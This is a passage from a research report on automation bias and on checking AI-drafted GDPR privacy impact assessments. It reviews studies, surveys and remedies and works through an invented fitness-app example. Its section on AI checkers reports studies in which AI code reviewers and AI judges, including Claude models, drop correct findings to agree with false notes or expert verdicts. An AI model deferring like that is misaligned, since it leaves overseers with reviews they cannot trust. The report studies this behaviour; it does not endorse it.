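There is less evidence about lawyers. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) argues that lawyers and judges may be especially prone to over-relying on AI because they see it as fast and impartial. The paper bases this on psychology and on court cases with invented citations, and does not test how lawyers respond to wrong advice.

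Mistrust alone does not guarantee a check either. In the ChatGPT study, developers generally doubted the chatbot's accuracy, yet some pasted its answers whole.

### Expecting someone else to check

People may accept AI answers unchecked because they expect a colleague to review their work. This explanation is plausible but has the least experimental support. None of the experiments above compared participants who were told a colleague would review their work with participants who were told nobody would. Bengio and colleagues note that the size of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it.

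Steven Randazzo, one of the researchers in the consultant study, told Walsh about pharmaceutical executives who thought they had already dealt with the risk by having people in the process. But the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people do not always review AI output effectively or consistently. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes over-reliance as an inappropriate transfer of responsibility from the psychologist's judgement to the system.

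DPIAs seem prone to this problem because several people handle the same document. The developer may expect the data protection officer to catch legal errors, while the officer assumes the developer has checked the facts about the product. An official who sees both names on the form may then approve it, and all three would be relying on checks that nobody made.

### Does expertise protect people?

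Expertise helps people catch wrong AI answers, but much less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale after seeing a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

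| Radiologist's experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones, but they still got over half of the images wrong. An employer who saw only the results with correct suggestions could not have told which radiologists could catch a mistake.

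Other evidence suggests that expertise protects people better when they do their own kind of work. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) reviewed studies of AI systems that explain their recommendations. They report that nine studies found automation bias and four did not. In all four that found none, experts did a task that matched their jobs. The same was true of three others, which found much weaker bias than the rest. The strongest evidence of bias came from paid online workers judging matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend.

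The count is approximate because the list of nine includes one study twice and the groups that Ziadeh and Knoche describe add up to ten, but the pattern is still informative. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants had no incentive to review the advice properly. But experts differ from online workers in knowledge as well as motivation, and the comparison does not separate their effects. The radiologists and the physicians in Pakistan were also working within their own fields, and wrong advice still affected them strongly. However, those trials used test cases, and doctors may take more care when a patient could be harmed.

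Evidence from real patients is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA, in which the researchers looked for signs that physicians had adopted its text. A classifier could hardly tell the notes of physicians who had PreA's help from those of physicians who did not, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. Physicians who had the chatbot's assessment in this trial therefore seem to have kept writing their own notes. The comparison would reveal widespread copying but could miss an occasional copied error.

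Experts sometimes ignore good advice as well. In a trial by Goh and colleagues (also summarised in *AI Consilium*), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 alone did well on the same task. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures such as reliance and acceptance often don't show whether AI is useful to clinicians. A low acceptance rate can mean that clinicians judged the advice carefully or that they missed a chance to benefit from it.

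### Which of these people does a DPIA writer resemble?

Any answer is an inference from studies of people doing other tasks, because no published experiment appears to have given developers a DPIA draft with planted errors and counted how many of the errors they kept.

A developer is an expert on the product but usually a novice in privacy law. The closest studies in Ziadeh and Knoche's survey are probably two that gave people with medical training a task outside their normal work, such as labelling medical articles by topic. Both found automation bias. The developer also has little personal reason to question the draft, because errors in it would mostly harm the people whose data is used. On the legal parts of a DPIA, a developer therefore probably behaves more like the online participants than like a physician treating a patient.

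Statements about the product are different, because the developer who wrote the deletion code may notice at once that "30 days" is wrong. But large systems have many developers, and one who worked only on the running maps may know as little about retention as an outsider. Whether that developer checks the answer depends more on the effort of finding out than on expertise.

A junior privacy analyst is working in their own field but has little experience, like the inexperienced radiologists. The analyst may know the GDPR better than the developer, but has to rely on other people for facts about the product. The task may also encourage deference, because the writer of a DPIA has to predict how likely and how severe each harm would be, and most of the studies in which Ziadeh and Knoche found automation bias involved making predictions.

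Unlike the participants in most of these experiments, developers and analysts may have days to finish a DPIA and colleagues to ask, so they could do better. However, the experiments mostly tested whether people accept a wrong answer to a question they can see. They provide very little evidence of how often people fail to notice what a draft leaves out, such as the fitness app's reports to employers.

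## How often do professionals check AI output?

In the largest survey, 42% of employees who use AI at work said they rely on its output without evaluating it "sometimes" or more often. More exact figures are hard to get because most checking happens outside the chat window, where nobody records it.

### What chat logs record

The best evidence on actual behaviour comes from Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026). The company, which makes the chatbot Claude, analysed 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. It used a Claude model to judge whether each showed any of 11 behaviours, such as clarifying a goal or checking a fact.

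In 1,209 of these conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. The table shows how much more or less common some behaviours were in those conversations than in the other 8,621.

| User's behaviour | Difference when Claude produced an artifact (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 |
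| Giving examples | +13.4 |
| Refining the result over several turns | +9.7 |
| Asking Claude to explain its reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checking facts | −3.7 |
| Identifying missing context | −5.2 |

People who wanted a finished product gave more instructions but questioned the result less. The largest drop was in identifying missing context, which is the hardest kind of problem to see in a pasted privacy review. The samples are large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the drop in fact-checking.

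Anthropic offers three possible reasons. People may see no need to question polished output. Some of these tasks, such as designing an interface, may depend less on facts. Or people may check the result elsewhere, for example by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. The second reason would not apply to a DPIA, so people writing one might check more than these averages suggest.

Anthropic also kept only conversations with several exchanges, so the sample leaves out the people most relevant here, such as developers who ask for a risk section once and copy the answer. The sample was not limited to professionals, and it probably includes many early adopters who are comfortable with AI.

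Users who refined Claude's work over several turns were 5.6 times as likely to question its reasoning as those who did not, and four times as likely to identify missing context. Part of the difference is probably because longer conversations give users more chances to do either. Refining a text also doesn't guarantee that the user checks it, since conversations with artifacts had more refinement but less questioning.

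### What people count as checking

A chat log records only what the user types, so it misses some of the best checks, such as a developer opening the database settings to verify an answer. Anthropic's data also counts some of the weakest checks as evaluation, such as asking Claude to explain its reasoning, although the explanation comes from the same model as the answer.

Suppose the fitness app's developer wants to check the chatbot's claim that the app deletes location data after 30 days. The app actually keeps the data for three years.

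| What the developer does | Independent of the chatbot? | Likely result | Visible in the chat log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rereads the sentence to see if it sounds right | No | 30 days sounds normal, so the claim stays | No |
| Asks the same chatbot if it is sure | No | The chatbot may withdraw the claim, but it doesn't know the true period | Yes |
| Asks another company's chatbot | Partly | The second chatbot doesn't know the period either | No |
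| Opens the GDPR | Yes | The law sets no 30-day limit, but it says nothing about this app | No |
| Opens the retention settings | Yes | The developer finds the three-year period | No |

Rereading is mostly a test of style, unless the developer already knows the true period.

The fourth row shows that a source must cover the claim being checked, as well as be independent. A developer who opened the GDPR would see that the draft's 96-hour breach deadline is wrong, because the law allows 72 hours, but would not learn how long this app keeps its data. All five developers could still truthfully say in a survey that they had checked the claim.

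### What employees say they do

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The University of Melbourne team ran the study independently, with partial funding from the consulting firm KPMG. The employee results come from more than 32,000 workers (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*). The survey ran between November 2024 and January 2025 (Desmarais, 2025, *Almost half of workers that use AI on the job dont trust it*), so the results are nearly two years old.

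Gillespie and colleagues asked employees who use AI how often they had relied on its output without evaluating the information. Thirty-four per cent answered "never", 24% "rarely", and 42% "sometimes" or more often. The study's headline figure of 66% includes those who answered "rarely".

In answer to another question, 56% said they verify the accuracy of AI output most of the time or always before using it. This is compatible with the 66%, because someone who checks nine answers out of ten belongs in both groups. If the same employees answered both questions, at least 22% were in both groups, since the percentages add up to 122%.

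These questions weren't limited to chatbots. Among employees who used AI, 73% used general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, but 45% also used voice assistants such as Siri, and 31% used generators of images, video or audio. Someone who trusts a voice assistant's weather forecast has relied on AI output without evaluating it. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how people treat a long legal document.

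The rates also differ between countries. The New Zealand figures below come from the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), and the Australian figures come from Melbourne Business School.

| | Relied on AI output without evaluating it | Made mistakes at work because of AI |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 51% | 46% |
| Australia | 57% | 59% |
| All 47 countries | 66% | 56% |

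Australian employees were less likely than average to report relying on unevaluated output but slightly more likely to report mistakes, possibly because people can only report the mistakes they notice. Employees who seldom check may have made many more mistakes than they know about, so a low figure in the last column does not necessarily mean few mistakes.

Gillespie and colleagues also found that 57% of employees had not been fully open about their use of AI, for example by presenting its text as their own. This can also prevent later checks, because a data protection officer who thinks an engineer wrote a system's description has less reason to compare it with the system.

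### The survey of compliance teams

The most relevant survey on whether professionals check AI output is *The state of AI in regulatory compliance*, a 2026 report from Enhesa, a company that tracks regulations and sells compliance products. According to EHS Today's *Skipping AI Review of Compliance Results in Higher Fines* (2026), the respondents were 273 senior decision makers in compliance, risk, law, sustainability, and environment, health and safety, all at multinational companies with at least 5,000 employees.

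Forty per cent of the teams act on AI-generated regulatory guidance "always or often without expert review". That is close to the 42% in the Melbourne survey, but the questions were different, so neither figure confirms the other. A compliance manager might look up the regulation personally and still answer that no expert had reviewed the guidance. Respondents were also describing their teams, and a senior manager may not know what each person does before sending a document.

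EHS Today also reports that 56% of teams had faced a negative outcome tied to unverified or incorrect AI output. If 40% often skip expert review, at least 16% of teams had a negative outcome even though they didn't often skip review. Some of these teams may have skipped it occasionally, and others may have done a review that missed the error.

The companies in Enhesa's sample use AI heavily, with 76% of teams either running it across the whole compliance function or letting it work autonomously on at least one core task. By contrast, Compliance Week and konaAI's *AI & Compliance Survey 2026* found that about 30% of compliance teams were not using AI at all, and another 27% had used it for less than six months. The 40% figure may therefore not represent smaller companies or teams new to AI.

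### Does skipping checks lead to fines?

In the finding that attracted the most attention, 37% of teams that skip verification entirely reported a regulatory fine, compared with 13% of other teams. Hodge (2026) reported in the trade publication Compliance Week that teams skipping checks were "nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine" (*Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report*, 12 November 2026). The wording is so close that Hodge is almost certainly describing the same survey.

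Some headlines overstate the data. EHS Today's title states that skipping review "results in higher fines", but the percentages show how many teams reported a fine, not how large the fines were. *Teams that skip AI output verification accuracy suffer for it* (Wright, 2026) also implies that the missing checks caused the harm.

They may have contributed, but other differences between the teams could produce the same figures. Suppose that overstretched compliance departments have a 40% chance of a fine and other departments a 10% chance, whether or not they check AI output. If 90% of the teams that skip checks are overstretched, and only 10% of the rest are, the expected rates are:

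- teams that skip checks: 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 10% = 37%
- other teams: 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 10% = 13%

The example produces exactly the reported rates even though checking has no effect in it. It needs a very uneven split, so a single hidden difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but several together could. For instance, companies in heavily regulated industries have more rules to break and more text to check.

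A company might also have been fined before it used AI, then bought an AI tool to prevent another fine. Honesty could link the two answers as well, because a manager who admits that the team never checks may be more willing to admit to a fine.

The number of teams that skip verification entirely is also uncertain. Skipping it entirely is a much stricter criterion than skipping expert review "always or often". If there were 30 such teams, 37% would be 11 of them, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 22% to 55%. Better evidence would come from following companies over time and recording whether each fine resulted from an AI error that a check would have caught.

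The publisher, Enhesa, also has a commercial interest in the subject. In slides from October 2025, it advertised "accurate, reliable AI tools as part of our solutions". It sells these tools and the regulatory data behind them, so it benefits if customers worry about unverified answers from other sources. This is a reason to want the full data before relying on the comparison, though it does not make the survey wrong.

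### How self-reports can mislead

Surveys may understate how often people skip checks. Gillespie and colleagues kept their questionnaire anonymous but warn that employees may still have hidden behaviour that makes them look bad. People may also forget answers they accepted without much thought, or count only rereading an answer as verifying it.

Surveys can also overstate how often professionals fail to check AI output that needs checking. Employees may report relying on unevaluated output because they remember accepting a reworded email, even though the email contained no facts to check. An expert who immediately recognises a statement as true may not think of this as evaluating it, and so may also report relying on unevaluated output.

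Employers often have no better information. Ethisphere, a company that assesses corporate ethics programmes, surveyed 134 organisations in June and July 2026 and advised them to make human review of AI output logged, sampled and reportable, rather than just "expected". If a company keeps no record of these checks, a manager who answers a survey about the team's habits is partly guessing.

Even honest answers would not show how many errors remain in a document, because the surveys count people or teams, not the many separate statements in a DPIA. Two developers could both reasonably say that they verify AI output "most of the time" and still leave different numbers of errors. In the earlier example, a draft has 40 statements, four of them false, and the writer recognises 60% of the false statements they check. A developer who checks a randomly chosen quarter of the statements in every draft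 leaves an average of 3.4 errors per draft. One who checks every statement in four drafts out of five, and nothing in the fifth, leaves an average of about 2.1.

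## What gets people to check AI answers?

Showing people the evidence, as a source or a quoted passage, is probably the most promising way to get them to check an AI answer. Making people think before they accept the answer has worked in some experiments but not in others, and explanations often make a wrong answer more convincing. The main experiments used meals, mazes, logic questions and news articles, so applying their results to privacy reviews takes some guesswork.

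A remedy can also make people reject correct answers. Someone who rejects every answer will never follow wrong advice, so the results below cover both following wrong answers and rejecting correct ones where possible.

### Answering first and other cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing means designing a tool so that people have to think before they accept its advice. The tool might ask for the person's own answer first, or make them wait for the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested such designs on 199 people. Participants looked at photos of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, 75% of which were right.

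When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it in 48% of choices under forcing, compared with 64% when the suggestion came with a simple explanation. Forcing undid only part of the harm, since people chose the right ingredient on these questions 27% of the time with forcing and 8% with explanations, compared with 49% without any AI. Over all questions, the forcing and explanation groups were about equally accurate, which implies that forcing lost people about as many correct answers when the AI was right as it gained them when the AI was wrong. People also rated the forcing designs as more complex.

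People often still over-rely on AI advice even when they answer the question themselves first. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), all of the nearly 400 participants answered each question before seeing GPT-4o's advice. On difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, participants who got plain advice still switched to GPT-4o's answer 56% of the time when it was wrong and differed from their own.

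In a newer paper, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on AI-assisted writing, which is closer to a privacy review. They gave 214 people five tasks, each with a plan and a draft from GPT-4o, and planted errors in three of the tasks. Some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to work out what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

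According to the paper's abstract, the assumptions exercise "most effectively reduced overreliance". Overreliance was lower with it than with the what-if exercise, but no forcing design differed significantly from the control group. Participants found the what-if exercise more helpful, although those who did it accepted flawed work most often.

A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants, is harder to interpret. The assumptions group was the most accurate in the raw data but the least accurate in the adjusted results. The adjusted results also reverse the order of all four groups, and of flawed and sound drafts. This may be because the researchers coded accuracy backwards. If so, the adjusted results would show higher accuracy with the assumptions exercise than with no exercise. As published, the study leaves unclear whether forcing helps with this kind of writing.

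Forcing also has a limit, because it encourages people to reflect without showing them where the error is. *VArify* (2026) makes this point about a different kind of AI tool. The fitness app's developer could think hard about the draft's 30-day retention claim and still not know that the true period is three years.

### What Privy's users proposed

Privy, the privacy tool that produced better-rated reviews than a template, already forces users to judge how relevant and severe each suggested risk is. *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (2026) describes these steps as deliberate "design frictions". The experiment did not compare Privy with a version without them, so their effect is unknown.

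Some participants in Lee and colleagues' study wanted more friction. One proposed that Privy hold back its AI-generated questions until users had written down their own ideas. Another asked for fewer suggestions at once. A third, who had seen 7 to 12 suggested risks, called them "a lot to juggle in my mind". Lee and colleagues did not test these proposals, and other participants wanted the model to do more of the work.

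Having people write down their own ideas before they see the AI's seems more promising than showing them fewer suggestions. It resembles the designs that reduced over-reliance in the meal experiment, and it keeps their search independent of the AI's. Showing fewer suggestions could make each one easier to judge, but it could also reduce the coverage that makes such a tool useful to a novice.

### Explanations

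An explanation can help people check an AI answer or lead them to accept it without checking. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the ease of accepting it. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

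An experiment tested the idea with mazes. Participants had to find which of four exits was real, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted route to the suggested exit, and when the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

Among the first 340 participants, the highlighted route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes but not in the small or medium ones. Written directions ("left, up, right") did not help even in the largest mazes, because people still had to trace every step. In one version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit. Only 15 people used that version, but the result suggests people will reject a wrong answer when the error is obvious.

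A chatbot's explanation is usually an argument for its answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations mostly made people agree with the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. The 308 participants answered hard yes-or-no questions with help from an AI that was wrong half the time. They agreed with 78% of its wrong answers when they saw only the answer, and with 83% when they also saw an explanation. For right answers, agreement rose from 67% to 78%.

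People agreed with 70% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% of those whose explanations were consistent. One of the contradictory answers included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but its figures put the share at about half.

A newer study, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), had a better result. People who saw only an AI's answers to LSAT questions got 48.5% right, while those who also saw explanations written by a language model got 72.5% right. The group with explanations also answered correctly more often when the AI was wrong, though still less than half the time.

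The difference between these two studies fits the maze results. Readers can test an explanation of a logic question using only the question itself, but they can't do that with a question about Brazil's population. A DPIA has statements of both kinds. An explanation of why a new purpose may need its own legal basis can help a developer think the point through, but an explanation of why the app deletes location data after 30 days doesn't help the developer check whether it does, and can make a false claim more convincing.

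### Links and quotations

Sources did better than explanations in the yes-or-no experiment. When the answer came with three links and no explanation, agreement with wrong answers fell from 78% to 68%, and agreement with right answers rose from 67% to 73%. With both links and an explanation, agreement with wrong answers was 77%, so the explanation removed most of the benefit.

Each participant had four questions with sources, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, against 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. Most people who opened a source still kept the AI's wrong answer. Opening a source also roughly doubled the time per question, from 1.1 to 2.1 minutes. The links were all real and relevant, which a chatbot's links may not be.

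Quoting the relevant passage saves the reader a click. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge 15 facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three passages that best matched the AI's answer, and the third had an explanation written by a language model, which the instructions described as a check by "a different AI".

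| | Full article | Passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between people shown the full article, passages or the AI explanation, but the types of mistakes they made did. The averages imply that people accepted about 26% of the wrong answers with the full article, 19% with passages and 60% with the AI explanation. Passages made people quicker and more suspicious, so they also rejected more right answers. For answers that summarised several parts of an article, people judged most accurately with the full text, though its lead over passages was not statistically significant.

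Quoting the retention settings beside the 30-day claim would make the error easy to see. Quoting a similar company's privacy policy could make the claim look sound, so the choice of source matters at least as much as showing a quotation. Quotations also don't help reviewers notice risks that the draft leaves out.

### Marks of uncertainty

Some tools highlight the least certain parts of a model's answer. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, one group saw GPT-4o's advice with its least probable words in red or pink. On logic questions, this group rejected wrong advice 62% of the time, compared with 44% for people who saw the advice without highlighting. They also followed correct advice less often (52% against 66%), but that difference was not statistically significant. In a second task, guessing the number of beans in a jar from photos, the highlighting did not make people better at telling good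 advice from bad.

Other results are mixed too. *PaperTrail* (2026), a paper on an interface that links an AI's claims to their evidence, cites a laboratory study in which confidence-based highlighting helped people catch errors. But in the newer LSAT study, people who saw the AI's probabilities got 47.0% right, about the same as those who saw only its answers.

These marks depend on the model's probabilities, which can be high for a false but typical figure such as the 30-day retention period. Confidence scores had the same weakness in Alrajeh's test of legal citations.

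The AI could also give no answer when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, found that this reduced the harm from wrong advice overall but increased false negatives (missed problems). The same could happen in a privacy review if the chatbot left out every risk it was unsure about. It would be safer for the chatbot to write an entry such as "recipients unknown, ask the sales team" than to write nothing.

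### Warnings and training

A plain warning worked surprisingly well in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. One group received advice that always ended with a note beginning, "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". On the logic questions, this group rejected more wrong advice and followed slightly more right advice, and took almost no extra time. The warning was the only remedy in the study that significantly improved the balance between rejecting wrong advice and following right advice.

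But it did not significantly improve that balance in the bean task. The researchers made 36 comparisons of this kind, so one or two could look significant by chance. Each person saw the note only four times, and the researchers warn that people may learn to ignore it. Someone who uses a chatbot every day has probably stopped reading the warning under the text box.

Encountering errors does not necessarily make people careful either. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, the first three AI figures were all wrong for half of the participants and all right for the rest. This made no meaningful difference to how well participants judged the next seven. Those who didn't notice the early errors would have had no reason to change their behaviour.

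The evidence on training is indirect. The trained physicians in Pakistan still followed wrong advice, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. On easy items where the AI was wrong, the cadets' odds of following it were about 60% lower than the public's, after adjustment for differences such as age, trust in AI and practice scores. West Point both selects and trains its cadets, so the gap may have little to do with training.

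### Making people answer for the result

Holding people personally responsible for a review should give them a reason to check it. The experiments here tested payment rather than personal responsibility, and their results conflict. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people followed fewer wrong suggestions when they earned $0.50 instead of $0.01 for each correct maze. Beck and colleagues found that a bonus made no meaningful difference.

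One possible reason is that anyone with enough patience can solve a maze, while many of Beck's participants may have lacked the knowledge to do better. If so, accountability will work best for statements the writer can check. A developer who expects blame for a false retention period may check the settings, but expecting blame won't help them verify a legal claim if they don't know privacy law.

Accountability could also make people hide problems. One participant in Lee and colleagues' study predicted that developers' Privy reports would never reach their leaders, because a developer "wouldn't want to get in trouble" for missing something. Another said that currently, if the privacy team doesn't raise an issue, "then we're not responsible for it". If a company punishes people for writing "we do not know", they will probably write confident guesses more often.

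### The case against forced checking

Critics object that forced checking annoys people, slows them down and leads them to reject good advice. Some evidence supports all three objections. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, people rated advice as less helpful with any of the remedies than without. One remedy left out the final answer, so people had to work it out from the advice. In the bean task, this nearly doubled the time they spent on the advice relative to their first guess.

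The table shows how each remedy changed the shares of wrong and right answers that people followed, in percentage points. Figures marked "about" are calculated from published averages, and the last three rows come from the logic questions. Some of the differences are not statistically significant.

| Remedy | Compared with | Wrong answers followed | Right answers followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing | Simple explanation | −16 | about −5 |
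| Explanation | Answer alone | +5 | +11 |
| Links to sources | Answer alone | −10 | +6 |
| Quoted passages | Full article | about −7 | about −7 |
| "Different AI" explanation | Full article | about +33 | about +7 |
| Uncertain words in colour | Plain advice | −18 | −14 |
| Final answer left out | Plain advice | −19 | −8 |
| Warning | Plain advice | −12 | +5 |

Only links and the warning improved both figures. Most of the other interventions made people either more suspicious or more trusting of AI answers in general. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from earlier research, in which over-reliance fell with forcing but people did not get better at deciding when to rely on the AI.

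General suspicion does more harm as models improve. Suppose a draft contains 90 true statements and 10 false ones, and coloured words affect the reader as much as they affected people in the logic task. The reader would accept about two fewer false statements and reject about 13 more true ones.

However, rejecting a true statement usually does less harm in a DPIA than in these experiments. Participants who rejected the right answer to a logic question ended up with a wrong one, whereas a developer who doubts a true retention period can spend ten minutes looking it up and then keep the sentence. The harm is greater if the developer deletes the sentence, or gets so tired of the checks that they click through them all.

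### Can a second AI do the checking?

If people won't check AI answers, a company might give the job to another AI. In the study by Irons and colleagues, people who believed a different AI had reviewed the answers let most of the wrong ones through, which is a warning about how people use such a check. This was a poor test of AI checkers themselves, because the researchers had told the model to justify each answer rather than look for mistakes.

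Two studies from late 2026 tested AI reviewers more directly and found that they can defer to other sources much as people do. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had language models review computer code for security flaws, with notes from an automated analysis tool. When the notes wrongly listed a safeguard as present, the share of real flaws that some models found fell by up to 19 percentage points. Notes that wrongly listed a safeguard as missing did not significantly reduce accuracy, because the models tended to look for the safeguard and find it.

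*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) studied AI judges that decide whether another AI has completed a task. The judges could inspect files, query databases and run tests. A false note that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. The two Claude models in the study often investigated, reached the right conclusion, and then changed it to agree with the expert.

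The studies differ on which false claims do more damage. Liu and Gao's models were more easily misled by reassurance, while Brown and colleagues' judges were usually easier to turn against good work than in favour of bad work. This may be because Liu and Gao used specific claims about the code, while Brown and colleagues used overall verdicts. In a privacy review, both findings are reasons not to tell the second AI that the draft has already passed a review.

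Asking the AI to be more careful did not reliably help in Liu and Gao's study. Checking each of the tool's claims separately, then showing the model which ones had failed, raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the assurances were false. A second model improved less, and not by a statistically significant amount. Brown and colleagues found that a note asking the judge to check something swayed it far less than one asserting an answer. "Does the app delete location data after 30 days?" is therefore probably a better prompt than "Confirm that the app deletes location data after 30 days".

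AI checkers catch some errors. In Song's test, pairs of AI reviews found roughly half of the planted errors, though no people reviewed the same material for comparison. The dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues is better evidence that an AI can catch what people miss. The physicians first answered alone, and after seeing the AI's answers they corrected far more mistakes than they introduced. A developer could likewise write the risk section first and then ask a chatbot what is missing.

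## How can an AI-drafted privacy review be checked, and what does it cost?

A writer can check an AI-drafted privacy review by splitting it into single claims, comparing each claim with evidence that did not come from the chatbot, and then searching the system for risks the draft leaves out. This would take roughly three hours for the 200-word example below, with most of that time spent finding the evidence.

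### An example draft

Take the fitness app from earlier, which records heart rate and running routes and sends employers a weekly report on their staff. Suppose that runners can also share routes on a public map, that the free version shows ads, and that a company in the United States hosts the data. The developer tells a chatbot about these last three features but forgets the employer reports. Both the app and the chatbot's answer are inventions for this report:

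> The app collects users' names, email addresses, heart rate and running routes. It keeps routes until the user closes their account. Users can share a route on a public map, and sharing is off by default. A cloud provider in the United States hosts the data under Standard Contractual Clauses. The free version shows personalised ads. The company must carry out a DPIA because the app processes health data on a large scale. Location data is a special category of data under Article 9 of the GDPR. With users' explicit consent, the company may use their heart-rate data to choose ads. Someone who sees a shared route could work out where the runner lives and when they are usually out. Unauthorised access to personal data could harm users. Users may lose control over their data when the company transfers it abroad. To reduce these risks, the app hides the first and last 200 metres of every shared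 route. The hosting provider encrypts all stored data. Users can turn off personalised ads at any time. The company will review its security measures regularly. If a high risk remains, the company must consult the supervisory authority before launch.

The passage has 16 sentences but 18 claims, because two sentences make two claims each. The claims in those sentences should be checked separately, since one can be true and the other false. The table sorts the claims by kind because each kind needs different evidence.

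| Claim | Compare with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **System** | | |
| Collects names, emails, heart rate and routes | Data map | Incomplete: also an advertising ID |
| Keeps routes until the account closes | Retention settings | False: three years |
| Users can share routes on a public map | Live app | True |
| Sharing is off by default | New test account | True |
| A US provider hosts the data | Contract, server settings | True |
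| The contract includes Standard Contractual Clauses | Contract | True |
| The free version shows personalised ads | Ad supplier's contract | True |
| **Law** | | |
| Large-scale health data requires a DPIA | Article 35(3), number of users | True |
| Location is a special category | Article 9 | False |
| Consent allows ads based on heart rate | GDPR, regulators' guidance | Unresolved: ask a lawyer |
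| A high remaining risk requires consultation | Article 36 | True |
| **Risks** | | |
| A shared route can reveal a runner's home | Who is harmed, and how? | Specific and plausible |
| Unauthorised access could harm users | Who is harmed, and how? | True of any product |
| Transfers abroad reduce users' control | Who is harmed, and how? | Too vague |
| **Measures** | | |
| Hides 200 metres at each end of a route | Live app, release plan | False: only planned |
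| The provider encrypts stored data | Contract, storage settings | True |
| Users can turn off personalised ads | Test account | True |
| Regular security reviews | Owner and date | Too vague: neither exists |

### A claim that passes, one that fails and one that is useless

The developer can easily confirm the claim "Sharing is off by default" by creating a new account, checking that the switch is off and noting the app version.

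The claim about hiding 200 metres is the most dangerous error in the passage. The team has designed this feature but not released it, so a shared route still starts at the runner's front door. A manager who believed the draft would think the company had dealt with one of its worst risks. The corrected text should call the measure "planned" and rate the risk as it stands today. It should also name a responsible team and give a timeline, which the EDPB asks for in the action plan. CEDPO (2026), a federation of data protection officers' associations, suggests that the plan also state how each measure affects the remaining risk.

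"Unauthorised access to personal data could cause harm to users" is true but useless, because it fits any product. A more useful version is "A former partner who guesses a runner's password could see three years of routes and find out where the runner now lives." An engineer can respond to that, for example by adding an alert for logins from new devices. The Spanish data protection regulator, the AEPD, recommends "scenario-targeted remedies rather than generic solutions" in *An Introduction to LIINE4DU 1.0* (2024), its note on finding privacy threats.

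### Checking the system and the law

A data map lists what data an organisation holds, where it comes from and where it goes. It is a good first check on the review's statements about the system, but it can be out of date, so live settings and contracts are better evidence where they exist.

Comparing the DPIA with the software supplier's contract could have revealed an omission at the football club FC Barcelona, which asked members to prove their identity online by matching a selfie with an identity document. The DPIA listed an "image (photograph)" but not the facial biometric data taken from it, although the contract referred explicitly to biometric vectors, the numerical descriptions of a face. The Spanish regulator found the DPIA inadequate and fined the club €500,000, according to PPC Land's *Spain fines FC Barcelona €500,000 for failing biometric data protection assessment*.

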